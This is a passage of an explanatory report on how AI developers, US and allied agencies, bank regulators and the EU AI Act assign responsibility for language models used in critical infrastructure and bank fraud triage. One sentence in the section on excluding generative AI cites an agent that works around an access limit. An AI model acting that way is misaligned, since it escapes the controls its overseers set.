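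These rules don't apply to the control-room assistant described earlier, because the policy exempts commands that a qualified person reviews before equipment carries them out. For high-risk recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, credit and insurance, the policy also requires that a qualified person review the output and that the individual concerned be told AI was involved. All eleven areas concern advice or decisions about individuals, so they don't include advice on running a grid. A utility could have Claude draft 20,000 switching instructions a year without meeting any of the high-risk requirements.

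The bank's payment assistant would probably also be exempt, because it carries out a decision a person has already made. An insurer may let the model pay claims without human review where the law allows, since the outcome favours the claimant. This rule makes sense for protecting claimants, but thousands of wrong payments could still ruin the insurer.

The policy is ambiguous about whether a utility may connect Claude to grid equipment. A reminder beside the rules on physical actions states that Anthropic's universal standards prohibit actions "related to" critical infrastructure, which, read literally, would rule out any such connection. The standards ban only disruption, unauthorised access and interference with military bases, so the reminder probably refers to attacks. A utility would still be wise to ask Anthropic before building such a connection.

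Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy update* explained that the company's high-risk requirements applied only to output that consumers saw, not to dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation or controls dangerous equipment, so a factory that uses Claude only internally now has to follow them.

Other developers take different approaches:

- OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Critical infrastructure and the safety components of products are both on the list.
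- Google's policy for generative AI requires human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights in areas such as health care and finance, without naming infrastructure. Google Cloud's general terms go further and bar uses in which a failure could be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment.
- Meta's use policy for its Llama models prohibits "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" among activities that risk death or injury.
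- Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires human oversight of decisions that could injure someone or seriously affect their rights or finances.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that disclaims any warranty and sets no limits on use.

| Developer | Attacking infrastructure | Operating infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
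| Anthropic | Banned | Allowed; extra controls if dangerous equipment acts without human approval |
| OpenAI | Banned, as harm to other people's systems | High-stakes decisions need human review |
| Google | Banned | Unmentioned in the AI policy; cloud terms bar dangerous uses |
| Meta (Llama) | Banned | Banned where it risks death or injury |
| Microsoft | Banned, as a cyberattack | Not named; human oversight where someone could be hurt |
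| DeepSeek (R1) | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

None of these policies sets a standard for how many errors a human reviewer must catch. Anthropic's is the most demanding. For high-risk recommendations, it requires a qualified reviewer who reviews the output "meaningfully" and has the authority to change it. A utility could still satisfy a human-review clause with reviewers who miss a third of the errors, as the doctors in the dermatology experiment did.

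### What a developer can see and enforce

Developers can enforce bans on using models for attacks much more easily than rules on using them to operate infrastructure. Software can often detect a request for malware, but a request for a switching plan looks much the same whether it comes from a control room or a training course. Developers also can't tell from the text whether the plant has an emergency stop, or whether the engineer read the plan before approving it.

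Usage policies are harder to enforce when customers reach a model through intermediaries. Anthropic's policy also binds customers who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on it. A utility could therefore be bound by the policy without knowing that it is using Claude. Anthropic may know only the integrator, whose account could mix requests from dozens of utilities, and a cloud provider may not pass the text of requests on to Anthropic. Anthropic can also negotiate different limits on use with some government customers, so the public policy may not show what a state-owned operator has agreed to.

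When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't see how the model is used after someone downloads it. Meta has the strictest rule on operating infrastructure but the least ability to enforce it. If a water company runs Llama on its own computers, Meta won't find out unless someone reports it, and Meta can't switch the model off.

Published enforcement figures give little information about infrastructure. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, which is good evidence that the company acts on what it detects. But Anthropic can ban accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its limits on supported countries, so the total doesn't show whether it has ever acted against an operator for lacking a safeguard.

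Developers also seek customers in some of the sectors that their terms restrict. Anthropic sells versions of Claude for financial services and health care, which are both on its high-risk list, but its policy allows such uses with review. Google Cloud advertises to energy companies and hospitals, while its general terms bar uses in which a failure could kill someone. These customers can use the service for office work, but they have to decide for themselves which tasks go beyond that. In November 2024, Meta made an explicit exception to its policy's ban on military use by opening Llama to US defence agencies and contractors.

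### The case for leaving it to the customer

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the customer. A plant's engineers know which cooling valve sticks and how long a shutdown takes, and Anthropic could not learn this about every site that uses Claude. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the same principle to cybersecurity and recommends that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. A utility controls its breakers and its reviewers, so it can do more than the developer to limit the harm from a wrong answer.

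Critics object that terms of use can move liability to the customer without anyone assessing the risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this objection. Under it, users who connect a model to hardware "should assess and understand" what could go wrong, how many people it could affect, and how much control they keep over the model. This is a fair outline of a deployment risk assessment, but it is only advice, whereas the physical controls are requirements. The policy also has no provision for recording the assessment or showing it to anyone. The advice covers only models connected to hardware, so it doesn't apply to the control-room assistant.

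Disclaimers do even less to prompt an assessment. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users acknowledge that language models "are still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety". A utility would sign commercial terms instead. A similar clause in those terms could affect who pays for the damage after a blackout, but it would not make a blackout less likely.

Liability could still reduce the risk indirectly, since a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. This incentive is strongest when the company bears most of the loss. For example, a factory that damages its own pumps will probably test the model more carefully next time. But in a regional blackout, households, shops and neighbouring utilities that never agreed to the terms bear much of the loss, so even a utility that weighs its own losses carefully will spend too little on prevention.

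## What does US and allied government guidance ask of developers and operators?

US and allied agencies ask developers to test their models and help customers assess the risks. They ask operators to assess those risks and keep people involved in consequential decisions. The guidance is voluntary. Government agencies have also struggled to assess risk. Auditors reviewed 17 federal assessments of AI risk to infrastructure and found that none fully combined the likelihood of a harm with its size.

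### The DHS framework of November 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* on November 14, 2024. Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) names the department's AI Safety and Security Board as joint publisher. The board included chief executives of leading technology and infrastructure companies, along with members of civil society. Alejandro Mayorkas, then DHS secretary, said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work and that all 23 board members supported the result, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Their support suggests that companies found the recommendations acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they are demanding.

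The framework covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. CISA, part of DHS, had defined the last category broadly enough to include both a model that misreads a rule and a utility that installs a sound model incorrectly.

DHS divided responsibilities among five groups: cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. The table compares some of its requests to developers and operators, as the law firms Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster summarise them.

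| | Developers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Enable customers to make their own risk assessments; support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks | Involve senior executives in key decisions |
| Preventing failure | Test reliability in normal conditions and a wide range of others; look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Keep people involved in consequential decisions that could harm infrastructure; protect AI systems from attack |
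| Openness | Label AI-generated content where feasible | Tell the public how they use AI to provide services |

Cloud providers should look for vulnerabilities and draw up backup plans with their customers. DHS asked civil society groups to educate the public and work with developers on standards, and it suggested that government could use laws and regulations to advance those standards.

None of the five groups is specifically for integrators, the companies that build products on someone else's model. An integrator that builds a switching assistant for a grid company might count as a developer, but it didn't train the model and it knows the control room less well than the grid company does. It is also the most likely to know both which model the product uses and what customers use the product for.

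Enabling a customer's risk assessment could require a lot from a developer or very little. The grid company in the earlier example would need the model's error rate on similar work, the conditions in which it performs badly, and a warning before each new version, rather than a general benchmark score.

DHS also asked developers to look for abilities that could affect infrastructure "when deployed in relevant high-risk contexts". This request is closer to a deployment test than anything in the frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since.

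On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting DHS secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including those of the board. A letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the move "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary to reinstate or replace the members. DHS instead abolished the board, effective March 7, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The same notice closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council.

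DHS did not withdraw the framework in that notice, and CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page lists it. The framework has never been legally binding. Mayorkas had expected the board's members to adopt its practices and persuade others to follow, but the board no longer exists.

### What auditors found in the government's own assessments

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess AI's risks to that sector every year. Nine agencies produced the first 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the assessments against six steps. The counts below come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

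| Step | Assessments that fully completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify safeguards | 16 |
| Match the safeguards to the risks | 0 |

Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk, so most of the others left out one of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, how likely the harm is. This also helps to explain the zero in the last row, because an agency that can't tell a frequent failure from a rare one has no good way to decide which safeguard to pay for first.

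The agencies had some good excuses for not estimating likelihoods. They had 90 days and little data on how companies in their sectors used AI, and DHS had not asked for likelihoods in its template. The lack of data is a stronger excuse for attacks than for ordinary mistakes, which an operator can count. But no agency could have counted mistakes across a whole sector in 90 days, and an average for the energy sector would be little help in judging any one control room.

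CISA officials told GAO that the DHS framework addresses the level of a risk's impact but not its likelihood.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance to the agencies. DHS agreed and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and GAO listed a new completion date of March 31, 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a pause in carrying out a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while the administration reviewed its policy. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about a hundredfold over the two-year delay.

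Trump also revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which removed the original basis for the yearly AI assessments. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On December 3, 2025, CISA and its partners issued guidance on AI in operational technology that is narrower than the DHS framework and much more useful to an engineer. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed it. The oil company BP, Cisco and several security firms contributed, but the acknowledgements list none of the leading developers of general-purpose models.

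CISA and its partners set out four principles for operators:

1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how it fails and how to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An established technology may do it as well with less complexity.
3. Set up governance and testing. The operator should assign responsibilities, and try the system on test equipment before it goes anywhere near the live plant.
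4. Build in oversight and failsafes. The operator should keep an inventory of AI components, log what goes in and out of them, and plan how to bypass them.

The advice on logging includes giving the AI system its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether an engineer or an agent had changed a setting, which most utilities reportedly cannot do today.

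The agencies' firmest statement in the document is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, since they may invent plausible but false answers. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the advice rules out using a language model to decide when to shut down a reactor.

It's less clear how the statement applies to a model that gives advice. Suppose the control-room assistant drafts the steps for isolating a power line before a repair crew works on it, and leaves out one breaker. The engineer who approves the draft has formally made the safety decision, but if the engineer approves drafts without checking them, the model has made it in practice. The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, but they set no limit on the share of errors a reviewer may miss, so an operator can't use the guidance to tell whether the engineer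 or the model is really making the decision.

The agencies also tell operators what to demand from the vendors of OT products that contain AI:

- explicit details of the AI features, written into the contract
- a list of the product's software components, with information on how the AI is built in and where its models are hosted
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
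- a policy on how the vendor may use the operator's data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can run on site or without a constant internet connection
- conditions for turning AI features on and off, with the operator in control

With the component list, ten grid companies could discover that their different assistants all run on the same model. The notice of bad advice is probably the most useful, but it has to pass through other companies, because the developer may find the fault while the grid company's contract is with an integrator or an equipment supplier. If the warning took three weeks to reach the grid company, an assistant that drafts 20,000 switching instructions a year would have drafted about 1,150 more in that time.

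The list does not include a measured error rate. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies advise operators to understand how many false alarms and missed detections to expect, and to learn how vendors test their products. A large utility may be able to get those figures from a supplier, but a small water company has much less bargaining power and may have to accept the standard contract.

CISA and its partners define AI risk by probability and consequence, but their fictional example of an assessment gives no figure for either. In the example, a company considers an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early.

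An operator that copied the example would leave out the cost of missed failures, which could easily exceed the cost of false alarms. Suppose each false alarm leads to an early replacement that wastes $200,000, and an unexpected breakdown costs $5 million. If the system raises five false alarms in ten years and misses one real failure, the false alarms cost $1 million, a fifth of the cost of the breakdown. The breakdown counts against the AI only if the company's old inspections would have caught the fault, but that is quite possible if the company cut those inspections to save money.

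### NIST's planned profile

The same agencies complain that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not OT. NIST, the US standards agency, has started on guidance that could help. In April it announced a "profile" that will adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). The profile is meant to point operators to particular risk management practices and then help them tell developers and suppliers what they need, in terms those companies can act on.

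For the control room, such a requirement might be fewer than one wrong switching instruction in 1,000 on the utility's own test questions, with a new test for every version of the model. Confirming this would take 3,000 answers without an error, which an engineer would need about 250 hours to mark. DHS had asked developers to give customers information. Under NIST's plan, customers would also send requirements to developers, and a developer that received the same requirement from 50 utilities would have a commercial reason to meet it.

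Sheh and Stanley also list "deterministic behavior" among the stringent needs of infrastructure, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. An operator that runs its own language model can turn off most of the randomness in its answers, but slightly rewording a question may still change the answer. The note gives eight examples of AI systems, and the closest to a control-room assistant is a "deterministic" diagnostic assistant that gives traceable reasons for its recommendations. NIST will have to decide whether the profile should explain how to use ordinary language models safely or steer operators towards other systems.

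NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026, and the concept note gave no date for one. The profile is easy to confuse with *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a separate NIST draft about cybersecurity.

More recent work at NIST suggests that the division of responsibilities is still unsettled. In May 2026 the agency held a workshop with more than 400 participants on handling incidents that involve "super intelligence", a term it applies to harm from malfunctions as well as from attacks and misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the findings, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, almost two years after DHS published a framework on roles and responsibilities.

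### Who has been given which task

Taken together, the DHS framework and the joint guidance divide the main tasks roughly like this:

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Test the model's general reliability | Developer |
| Decide whether AI suits the job, and test it in that setting | Operator |
| Warn of bad advice | Vendor |
| Agree who is responsible for what | Operator, with the AI manufacturer, OT supplier and any integrator |
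| Estimate the likelihood and cost of errors at the site | Operator, by implication |
| Check that estimate from outside | Nobody |
| Count how many operators rely on the same model | Nobody |

US and allied agencies have given the job of assessing a particular deployment to the operator, who knows the plant best, so the claim that nobody has this job is too strong. But an operator can skip the assessment without breaking a rule in either document, and may never find out if it did the assessment badly. Bank supervisors expect much more from the firms they oversee.

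Tasks are easiest to neglect when several companies share them. FirstEnergy's computer staff did not warn its control room about the failed servers, even though they all worked for the same company. An operator, an integrator and a developer are separate businesses with separate legal interests, so they have more reason to withhold bad news from each other. However, the joint guidance puts the operator in charge of deciding who does what, which is better than making everyone equally responsible for it.

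There is little evidence on whether operators follow this advice. Neither document requires them to report what they do, and GAO's audit covered federal agencies, not companies. Pendleton and colleagues, who spent a year studying AI in infrastructure, conclude that few guardrails have emerged to manage its worst risks. This is an informed judgment about the whole field, but they don't report how many companies log their models' output or test models before use. The SANS survey suggests that many operators would struggle to follow the advice to fall back on manual operation, although its question wasn't about AI.

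CISA seems unlikely to collect better figures soon. In its new strategic plan, it promises "data-driven guidance" on dependence on outside suppliers, which could include model developers, but it mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Another proposal would make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres from cyberattack (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). That would help keep the models running, but it would not show how a utility uses them. State regulators may be better placed to find out, since New York has already audited its utilities' use of AI. They could ask each utility for its list of AI components, its latest test results and the date staff last practised working without the model.

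## What are banks expected to do before relying on a model they did not build?

From 2011 to April 2026, US regulators expected a bank to test a purchased model on its own business, have independent staff challenge it, and keep checking it while using it. They then replaced that guidance with a shorter version that leaves out generative AI. A bank that uses a language model still has to manage the risk, but it must work out most of the checks itself.

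### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7. It applied to quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators named two main sources of risk. A model can be wrong, or a bank can use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit. An unchanged model can therefore become riskier when a bank moves it to a new product, just as the retailer's copywriting model would if it were used in a control room.

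The regulators expected a bank to do five things:

1. Keep an inventory of its models, recording each one's purpose, inputs, restrictions and responsible staff.
2. Check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions suit the job.
3. Compare the model's output with what later happened, for instance by counting how many borrowers defaulted.
4. Monitor the model in use, review it at least once a year, and validate any material change.
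5. Arrange "effective challenge" by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval, and have enough authority to get it changed.

Bought models had to meet the same principles as models built in-house. The vendor was supposed to supply test results and explain the model's limitations, and the bank then validated its own use of the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. The bank also needed a plan in case the product became unavailable.

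The regulators wanted the depth of this checking to depend on materiality, or how much a model's failure could harm the bank's finances. A model that sorts customer surveys could get a short review, while one that helps set the bank's capital would need a long one, even if both had the same error rate. This is a form of consequence weighting, although the regulators looked mainly at harm to the bank, which can differ from harm to its customers.

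### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also called SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. Two law firms compared the versions, Sullivan & Cromwell in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and Orrick in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

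| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC later used $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Most quantitative methods that produce estimates | Complex methods only |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Validators | Detailed advice on independence | Enough independence to be objective |
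| Loss of a vendor's model | Contingency plan | No explicit plan |

The new version handles materiality better. Regulators now define it by the model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. They then weigh the model's inherent risk, including its complexity and data quality, in that context. This is close to multiplying likelihood by consequence, but it doesn't require the actual calculation.

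The 2026 guidance is weaker on enforcement than the 2011 guidance. The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", and banks spent heavily on meeting them. The 2026 text rules out supervisory criticism for non-compliance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Regulators can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model would therefore have to show that using it was unsafe, which is harder before anything has gone wrong.

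### What still applies to language models

In a footnote, the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that these systems remain subject to the general expectations for banks. Laws on lending, privacy and money laundering also apply whatever technology a bank uses.

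In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reported that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical while the technology was changing so quickly, and argued that banks still had to deal with its risks.

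The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners. It concerns "super intelligence", the US government's new name for artificial intelligence in general, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. The OCC notes that a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors, including whether a decision can be reversed and how many permissions the system has.

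Banks do not have to answer these questions in advance, because the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Banks will presumably read it anyway to learn what an examiner may ask.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state regulators' umbrella group had published a similar document for state examiners, with questions, document requests and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the state document may matter more than SR 26-2 for many small banks.

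### A language model that sorts fraud alerts

Suppose a bank's statistical software flags 1,000 payments a day as possible fraud, of which 20 really are. The bank buys a product in which a developer's language model reads each alert and either closes it or passes it to an investigator. The model closes 800 alerts a day. At ten minutes an alert, that saves 133 hours of work. But if it closes 5% of the real frauds by mistake, one a day gets through, and at $3,000 each they cost the bank $1.1 million a year. (The figures are invented, and a fair comparison would subtract the frauds that investigators used to miss.)

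SR 26-2 covers the software that raises the alerts but excludes the language model used to decide which ones to ignore. A bank that followed the 2011 steps anyway would run into several problems.

For its model inventory, the bank can easily record what the product is for, but it may have to press the integrator to find out which developer's model the product uses, and which version.

To assess a model's conceptual soundness, a validator would normally ask whether the training data resemble the bank's customers. Developers of language models seldom disclose enough about the data to tell, and the model has no stated theory of fraud to examine. The written reason it produces for closing a fraud alert may not reflect how it reached the decision. The bank can instead change details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name or the order of the transactions, and count how often the answer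 changes. This test can expose a flaw, but it can't show that the design is sound.

**Defined output.** Nobody can calculate an error rate from comments like "probably a holiday purchase". This problem is the easiest to fix, because the integrator can make the model choose between "close" and "investigate" and give a fraud score from 0 to 100. The 2011 definition of a model required a quantitative output, so a tool that wrote only comments might have fallen outside it, although the regulators wanted rigorous controls on such tools too.

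If the model wrongly closes an alert, the bank finds out only if somebody later reports the fraud. Investigators could recheck a random 40 of the 800 alerts closed each day, without seeing the model's reasoning. If one in 800 closed alerts is a missed fraud, they would find about one every 20 days, or three in 60 days. If a new version of the model doubled the miss rate, they would expect to find six in 60 days. But they would find six or more about 8% of the time by chance even if the rate had not changed, so two months of rechecking might not show whether the new version misses more fraud.

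A fixed test works much faster. The bank could run 300 past frauds through each version before using it. A version that misses 5% would close about 15 of them, and one that misses 10% would close about 30. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. But the test contains only frauds that somebody caught, and fraudsters change their methods, so the bank also needs the daily sample to find kinds of fraud the test leaves out.

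The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate a model again after a material change. But a bank can't validate a change to a cloud model if the developer doesn't announce it. The bank's contract could require advance notice of changes and a fixed version for a stated period. While the old version remained available, the bank could run it alongside the new one, as the 2011 guidance recommended for adjusted models. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers would avoid this problem.

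The 2011 guidance treated frequent overrides by staff as a sign that a model needed work. With a language model, very rare overrides should also worry the bank, because staff may have stopped checking. In this case investigators never see most of the closed alerts, so they can't override those decisions, and the daily sample is the only real challenge to them.

If the developer withdrew the model for 19 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, investigators would have 15,200 extra alerts to clear. Clearing them as they arrived would take about 17 more people working eight-hour days. A second model would be cheaper, provided the bank had already tested it on the 300 frauds.

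The 2011 guidance also required a bank that could not validate a model properly to document the gap, tell senior management and users, and add other controls. Here the bank could send every alert above $10,000 to an investigator, whatever the model decided. Together, these substitutes make a reasonable case for letting the model close alerts on small card payments. The case for large transfers is much weaker, because one missed fraud could cost more than a year of missed fraud on small payments.

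If the product also handled money-laundering alerts, the bank would have legal duties to detect and report suspicious activity. Orrick notes that the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on models for this work without replacing it. The statement covered rapid updates and duplicated testing, which matter more for a language model than for the older software the agencies had in mind.

### British and European rules

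The UK kept language models within its guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, brought its guidance, SS1/23, into effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. SS1/23 defines models to include those with qualitative outputs, so the fraud assistant would probably count even if it only wrote comments. The regulator also expects banks to grade each model by importance and complexity, and to name a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

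SS1/23 says a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards. A bank could hardly do this in full for a language model whose training data it has never seen. It would have to rely on limits and extra checks, much as an American bank would have done under SR 11-7. The advantage of the British approach is that somebody has to record the shortfall and take responsibility for it.

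Banks are also subject to rules and guidance on suppliers. Under non-binding US guidance from 2023, banks should investigate a supplier before signing, monitor it afterwards and plan for the end of the contract, and they remain responsible for whatever the supplier does. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, legally requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and to have audit rights and an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions. The UK similarly expects exit plans for important outsourcing. If fraud triage counts as important, a European bank therefore needs a way to replace the model, whereas SR 26-2 does not explicitly call for one, even for the models it covers.

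None of these supplier rules sets an acceptable miss rate, so a bank could have an excellent contract, full audit rights and a tested exit plan for a model that misses one in five real frauds.

### How banks check these models in practice

There is little published evidence on how banks validate general-purpose models. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because of third-party models. That figure covers all kinds of AI, and a firm can test a model well without understanding its inner workings. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks in April as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose models.

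Bank examiners may provide better evidence. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Examination findings are usually confidential, though, so outsiders will learn little unless regulators publish totals, such as the number of banks that retest a model after an update.

### Should generative AI have been left out?

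The main argument for the exclusion is that the old checks are poorly suited to these systems. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, points out that the risks of generative and agentic AI go beyond traditional model risk. For example, an agent that works around an access limit is as much a security problem as a modelling one. Detailed rules could also become outdated, since the previous guidance stayed in place for 15 years. Full validation would also be excessive for a tool that tidies emails. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wanted lighter treatment for low-risk uses of AI.

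Bankers had reason to welcome the revision, because regulators had often evaluated their AI under guidance that predated generative AI, as the head of the American Bankers Association noted (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the new text leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves. The article cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this is a weak argument because hardly anyone was using such products in 2021.

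Others want regulators to do more. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder to criticise banks. That request concerned AI-enabled risks in general, not just model validation.

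The critics have the better case on scope. Low-risk uses didn't need an exclusion, because the materiality test already lets a bank do very little checking of a tool that tidies up emails. The exclusion removed the call for rigorous checks where a language model is used for important work. The regulators could restore that call by applying the materiality test to every AI system without prescribing which checks to use. The fraud assistant would then need at least as much scrutiny as the software that feeds it.

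## What does the EU AI Act require when a general-purpose model becomes a safety component?

If an AI system counts as a safety component in infrastructure, the EU AI Act requires the company that sells it to estimate its risks, test it and document it. The company that uses it must supervise it. None of these duties applies before December 2027. It is unclear whether a control-room assistant that only gives advice counts as a safety component, because some of the European Commission's examples suggest that it does and others suggest that it doesn't.

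### The legal test

Article 6 of the Act classifies two groups of AI systems as "high-risk". The first is regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and their safety components, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which include systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

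The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if either of these is true:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The Omnibus also excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, automation and improving efficiency. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, even if its maker markets it as a convenience feature.

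A system can meet one part of the definition without meeting the other. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave a household example in May. An AI system that tunes the flame in a gas appliance to save energy has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault is discomfort or a higher bill.

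*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes a purpose-based and a consequence-based route to becoming a safety component. Under the first, a company largely controls the classification through its manuals and sales material. Under the second, classification depends on what the system can damage, so moving an unchanged model to a more dangerous job can change its legal status. The European Commission says a failure must be more than a theoretical possibility. Purely financial loss doesn't count.

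### The Commission's infrastructure examples

The Commission wrote the gas example for regulated products. For infrastructure it seems to apply a narrower test. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft requires a system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, and it excludes systems that merely inform or support staff. It also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. These examples come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which the Commission runs:

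| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Answering questions about a network maintenance guide |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; translating between a transport control centre and drivers | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure in a monitoring system | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems keep working |
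| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Spotting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Warning the control room of likely outages; forecasting demand |

The two electricity entries are hard to reconcile, because both systems detect problems and leave the decision to staff. The Commission excludes the outage warnings partly because a false warning would not cause an outage, but this overlooks missed warnings. The only job of FirstEnergy's alarm software was to warn staff, and its failure to do so contributed to the 2003 blackout.

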